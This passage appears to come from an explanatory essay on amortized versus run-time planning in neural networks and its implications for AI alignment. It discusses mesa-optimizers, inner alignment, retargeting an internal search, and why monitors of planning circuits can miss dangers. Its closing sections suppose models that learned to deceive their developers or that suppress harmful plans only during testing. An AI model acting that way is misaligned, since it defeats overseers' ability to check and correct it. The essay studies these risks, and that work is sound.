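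A third view is that the evidence supports neither side, because both were arguing about robots. Brooks's robot had to cope with noisy, contradictory sensors in a building where people moved things. He refused to build an artificial environment for it because he thought it was a mistake to design a world in which simple models are exact. Chess and Sokoban are such worlds, since the network receives a perfect description of the board and nothing changes while it computes. Success in these games is weak evidence about whether a mobile robot should maintain a central model. Neither camp, moreover, expected a general training method to produce the control system.

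This is a good reason for caution about robots, but it does not apply to the whole dispute. The participants made general claims and tested them on games and blocks. Ginsberg's doubts about chess, Chapman's use of Blockhead and Kirsh's claims about absent things all apply to systems that are not robots. The networks provide evidence about each, some of it unfavourable.

According to the fourth reading, the two sides were answering different questions. Good behaviour often requires someone or something to work out consequences, as the deliberative side argued, but the reactive side was right that this need not happen while the agent acts. Schoppers's universal plans cleanly separate working out consequences from acting. By the end of 1989, even the opponents recognised a version of this distinction. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished pure reactive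 plans, which specify an action for every situation, from caching plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He thought Chapman and Schoppers would accept the division.

This reading explains the most, but it makes the dispute look more like a misunderstanding than it was. Ginsberg and Chapman disagreed about whether an agent should plan at run time. Ginsberg held that an agent in an uncertain world must always think before acting. Chapman replied that planning, as researchers then understood it, required too much computation and reactive systems were too short-sighted for even a combination of the two to be useful. Recent work by Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues counts against Chapman's view of the combination. Their game-playing agents did better when a learned gate set the length of the search than with any fixed amount of search.

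The Sokoban network also makes the two questions harder to separate. It learned a way of finding routes during training, but it still has to find the route in each new level. Describing a system like this as planning in training and reacting at run time is therefore incomplete.

The remaining disagreement is about how much an agent should compute when it acts, and the answer depends on the task. In Blocksworld, a trained policy did better on its own than with a limited search, but in Go, search still gave a large advantage after training.

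## What amortized planning would change for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. How much an agent plans as it acts matters for this effort, because an agent that compares plans needs a standard for comparing them. Researchers could hope to find that standard inside a network, inspect it and perhaps replace it. If the planning happened during training instead, the network may hold only the results, with its goal spread over many stored values and habits.

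### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the usual vocabulary. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through settings of a network's parameters. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses to score its options is its mesa-objective.

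The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective, which is the criterion used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek either doors or red things, and both would earn full reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong objects. Making the mesa-objective match the base objective is called the inner alignment problem, and choosing a base objective that matches what people want is called the outer alignment problem.

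A system can serve a purpose without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Hubinger called the definition of an optimizer "very mechanistic" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, since it requires a search inside the system. Even a system that does no searching, such as a bottle cap, has a behavioural objective, which is the goal its actions appear to serve.

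In the eight-payoff tree, only the searcher clearly fits the definition. The reflex agent stores seven actions and no payoffs, so reading its memory would show what it does but not which payoffs made those actions good. The middle agent compares two stored values left over from an earlier calculation, so its objective lies partly in the comparison and partly in the values.

### When training would favour search

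Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the work of optimization can happen in training or at run time. When developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, they expected training to do most of the work and leave a network of heuristics, which is close to what amortized planning describes. They used a toy model to show when this might change. Suppose a network faces N kinds of situation, and each needs its own policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Building in the ability to do x bits of optimization at run time uses up f(x) of these, and training spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. The best x is the one that maximises

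(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If each run-time bit takes 20 bits of training, this equals P/N + x(1 − 20/N). Run-time search isn't worthwhile with fewer than 20 kinds of situation, while the network should do as much as it can with more than 20.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. In Blocksworld, one compact rule covers an enormous number of situations, so a model can learn the rule once during training and reuse it.

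Hubinger and colleagues also expected a penalty on running time to favour stored heuristics. A penalty on program length should favour search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of answers. Memory between steps should also favour search, since it allows longer calculations.

One tentative prediction was that a network that learned to play chess well through ordinary Q-learning would plausibly have to run something like a tree search internally. Searchless chess networks, which play strong chess, provide a partial test. Researchers have found look-ahead in Leela's network but no tree search. This counts somewhat against the prediction, although these networks learned from the results of search instead of by Q-learning, and they remain much weaker than engines that search. The Sokoban network, which has memory between steps, better fits the expectation of internal search.

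Developers may also be able to influence how far-sighted a policy is through their choice of reward. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), transformers rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like an optimal planner, while those rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a policy that considers only the value of its next piece of information. However, this comparison of behaviour can't show whether the transformers plan when they run.

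### Direct and amortized optimizers

In 2022 Millidge argued that systems that search for answers and systems that have learned them differ in how safe they are. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of his argument, describes a direct optimizer as one that searches for a high-scoring response to each new situation, and an amortized optimizer as one that evaluates a function it learned in training. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can behave arbitrarily differently from how it behaved before, while an amortized optimizer is limited by how well its learned function generalizes.

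Safety work on a direct optimizer concentrates on its objective, but developers of an amortized optimizer can also work on the training data. If the data make harmful behaviour very unlikely, fitting them better should make the system safer, and the main remaining danger is that the system generalizes wrongly. Millidge thought that amortized systems would probably be safer overall and less prone to sudden jumps in ability.

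Some of the chess evidence supports him. When the pieces started in shuffled positions, the network that Mészáros and colleagues trained mostly opened with moves that are popular in standard chess. But a familiar action can have a different result in a new situation, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever for food that has spoiled and no longer gets anything it wants. One commenter on the summary points out that an amortized policy can resemble a direct optimizer in training, then diverge from it arbitrarily far in situations where the policy's behaviour no longer matches the objective.

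Search can also add new behaviour to the training data. In self-play, it finds good moves that the network would not have chosen, and the network learns them. After many rounds, the policy may behave very differently from the original, even if it stays close to its latest data in each round.

Many systems combine direct and amortized optimization. MuZero searches using a learned model and learned values, and people sometimes plan and sometimes act from habit. Millidge expected advanced AI to combine the two as well, relying mostly on amortization. His distinction then applies to parts of a system, and the system's safety depends on how those parts interact.

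An amortized network may even contain a direct optimizer. A commenter on the summary notes that a direct optimizer, as described there, sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. Millidge considered this possible but thought that powerful internal search would be difficult with a fixed number of layers and no recurrence. That argument is less reassuring now because the Sokoban network is recurrent and searches for routes, some language models run their layers more than once, and models that write out their reasoning can search over many forward passes.

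Anyone who can run an amortized policy can also add explicit search to it. Search makes Leela's policy much stronger without changing its parameters. In the search rule used for AlphaZero-style programs, the bonus for trying a new move is c · p · √N, where p is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of simulations so far. For a move with a probability of 0.1%, the bonus is 0.02c after 400 simulations and c after a million. Longer searches therefore examine moves that the network would almost never play by itself, and the program plays them if they score well. A safety test of the network alone would not cover those choices.

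### Whether the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and present the Sokoban network as an example. They set aside an earlier claim about transformers that solve regression problems internally, because that isn't agentic behaviour. They also list four things that a search algorithm needs, so readers can check their claim piece by piece.

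| What a search needs | What the Sokoban network has | How fully it meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of states | The current board and a map of planned moves | Partly, since researchers have found no complete future boards |
| A model of what actions do | Kernels that encode where a push moves a box | Mostly, for a single box |
| A rule for what to explore next | Stronger weights for going straight than for turning | Yes |
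| A value for choosing between plans | Activity that targets strengthen and obstacles weaken | Partly, since the known comparisons are between directions at one square |

Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicit objective, which is harder to find. Some channels mark where the targets are, but researchers have not identified a component that scores a finished plan or board. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into how routes start, grow and fade.

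The network meets a loose reading of the definition because it generates alternative routes and uses learned, value-like signals to choose among them. A strict reading also requires evidence of an explicit objective that ranks whole plans, which no one has found yet.

Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the values in the path channels, the parts of the network that hold its planned routes, do not include this penalty. When the network chose a 13-square route over a 7-square one that connected later, the six extra pushes reduced its reward by 0.6.

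Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference benign, and in ordinary levels it is. But it also shows how a learned preference can match the reward in training while leaving out one of the reward's terms. The network has a separate output that predicts future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this output probably estimates the plan's length by counting active squares. If so, the network has information about length that it does not use to choose a route. A researcher who read only the reward prediction could wrongly conclude that the agent picks routes by their length.

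### Changing the target of a search

If a network does contain a search with a separate objective, developers might be able to replace the objective. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that an advanced AI will develop a general-purpose internal search and an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends. Researchers would find both and set the search to pursue the concept. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because people would set the internal objective directly. They would still have to choose the right target, and he doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

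In the eight-payoff tree, stored planning makes an agent's goal harder to change. Suppose the new goal is the smallest payoff instead of the largest. The searcher needs only one rule reversed, "take the larger", and it then goes right, left, left and gets 1. With the same change, the middle agent starts by going left, because the stored value there is 5 and the one on the right is 9. It then goes right and left and ends with 2. Its stored values still describe the best results under the old goal, so they lead the new search the wrong way. The reflex agent has no rule to reverse, so someone would have to rewrite five of its seven stored actions.

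Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but most of the work would be generating good ones, so changing how the model chooses among them might achieve little. Another commenter imagined retargeting Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible. Its search could still run, but its endgame tables and shortcuts for recognising winning moves would be useless.

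Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance helps guide a search towards any destination, and a program can derive it by ignoring the walls. He expects a general system to be able to produce such shortcuts for new goals. Shah accepted that a network could work this way, but still expected real systems to be more specialised and to rely less on search. The chess evidence is closer to Shah's view. The look-ahead in Leela's network varies with the position, and the last layers can override it. Researchers have found no single objective in the network that could be replaced, and giving it a new goal would probably require changing many patterns and preferences.

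The Sokoban network is a better candidate for retargeting, but Bush and colleagues changed its route rather than its goal. A closer test of Wentworth's idea would be to write a false target into the channels that mark targets and see whether the network builds a complete plan to reach it.

Language models can take new goals from their instructions, and researchers have begun to locate these goals inside them. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model as it wrote programs in several steps. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next step, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they moved this output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out at least part of the same step up to 96% of the time, so the representation describes what to do more than which words to write.

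However, the model could still do most of its work when Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped those 122 heads from reading the task. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. The model also seems to read its goal from the prompt repeatedly and compare it with the progress so far, so an edit made once may not last if the original instruction is still there. *Editing the Goal* (2026), which tries to change a robot policy's goal, reapplies its edits every time the policy runs. It also tests whether the rest of the instruction and the camera images carry the goal. In both studies the goal comes from an instruction, so these methods may not work on a preference that training has built into the parameters.

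A developer may also see the right answers after an edit and wrongly conclude that the model now has the right goal. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a model to keep track of a changing state. When they edited its internal record of that state, the model applied the next operation to the edited value, which is what retargeting needs. But in two other tests, common steering methods added vectors 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change between tasks, so they could shift the output without recreating the state that the model normally uses.

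*The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that an AI's concepts of the things people care about may exist but be very fuzzy. A search that optimizes hard for a fuzzy concept could exploit the places where the concept differs from what people meant.

### What looking for plans can miss

Correctly identifying a planning circuit isn't enough to predict what a system will do. In thousands of puzzles, the middle layers of Leela's network compute a winning move, but the network plays a different one. A monitor that read only those layers would predict the wrong move each time. In a system that might cause harm, such a monitor could raise false alarms about plans that later layers reject. Tests could also miss a danger if learned caution suppressed harmful plans during testing but failed in unfamiliar situations.

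Other learned tendencies can interfere with a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to walk through a grid to a goal square. When the route went through a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. One explanation is that keys are usually worth having in the text it learned from. Probes could recover the goal's approximate location from the model's activations, but an observer who knew only that location would not have expected the detours.

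A network that doesn't search can be dangerous too. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe goal, and that it is unclear whether this requires search. In the corridor example, the trained agent walks 12 steps to its goal without looking ahead. It would pursue a harmful goal just as effectively, and its activations would contain no 12-step plan for a monitor to find. A model could also learn a harmful routine from examples in its data, or because the routine earned reward, and repeat it as a reflex.

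Stored plans have limits that search does not. A reflex agent may fail when someone blocks its usual route. A policy with no run-time search also can't work out for the first time that deceiving its developers would help it. It could still have learned to deceive in training, if deception earned reward, and could do so again in similar-looking situations. Developers can look for such habits in the training data and in behavioural tests, but a test will reveal a habit only if it includes something that triggers it.
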